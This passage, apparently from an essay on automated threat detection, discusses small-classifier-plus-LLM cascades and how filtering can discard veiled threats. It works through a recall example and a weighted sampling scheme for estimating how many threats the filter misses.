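The third compromise is to let a small classifier handle the easy messages and pass the rest to a large model. Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?*, divide comments into three kinds. A small model classifies those whose meaning seems clear from the surface. A language model first writes an explanation for comments that allude to particular people or events. A more elaborate system tries to infer the missing context for ambiguous comments. Wang and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on four datasets and a shorter average running time than existing methods based on large language models.

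The small model that sorts the comments uses only their text, so it could easily put the shop message among the comments with a clear surface meaning. The more capable systems would then never receive it. If the message did reach the last group, the language model could suggest a protection racket as an explanation but couldn't check whether there was one.

Suppose a platform receives a million messages a day, including 900 open threats and 100 veiled ones. A filter passes on 20,000 messages, among them 95% of the open threats and 20% of the veiled ones. Even if the large model makes no mistakes, the system catches

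0.95 × 900 + 0.20 × 100 = 855 + 20 = 875

threats. Its overall recall is 87.5%, and the large model reads only 2% of the messages. But the filter has discarded 80 of the 100 veiled threats before the large model could read them.

Passing on only the filter's uncertain cases can make this worse, because a classifier that relies on a shortcut is often confident when it is wrong. The toy classifier described earlier gave a veiled threat a 4% probability of being a threat. A system that passed on only messages with probabilities between 20% and 80% would discard the threat.

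It can help to send some messages to the large model whatever their filter score. A platform could send any message that the recipient reports or objects to, or every message between two people who have been quarrelling. It could also send a random sample of the discarded messages, but threats would be rare there. The 980,000 discarded messages in the example contain 125 threats, so a sample of 10,000 would include only one or two.

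Yue and Vance address a similar problem in measuring toxicity by having people label more of the most informative comments and recording each comment's chance of selection. A platform could sample 10% of discarded messages from quarrels and 0.1% of the others. Each threat found in the first group would count as 10, and each in the second as 1,000. This would give an unbiased estimate of how many threats the filter misses, if reviewers can see enough of the conversation to recognise the threats.
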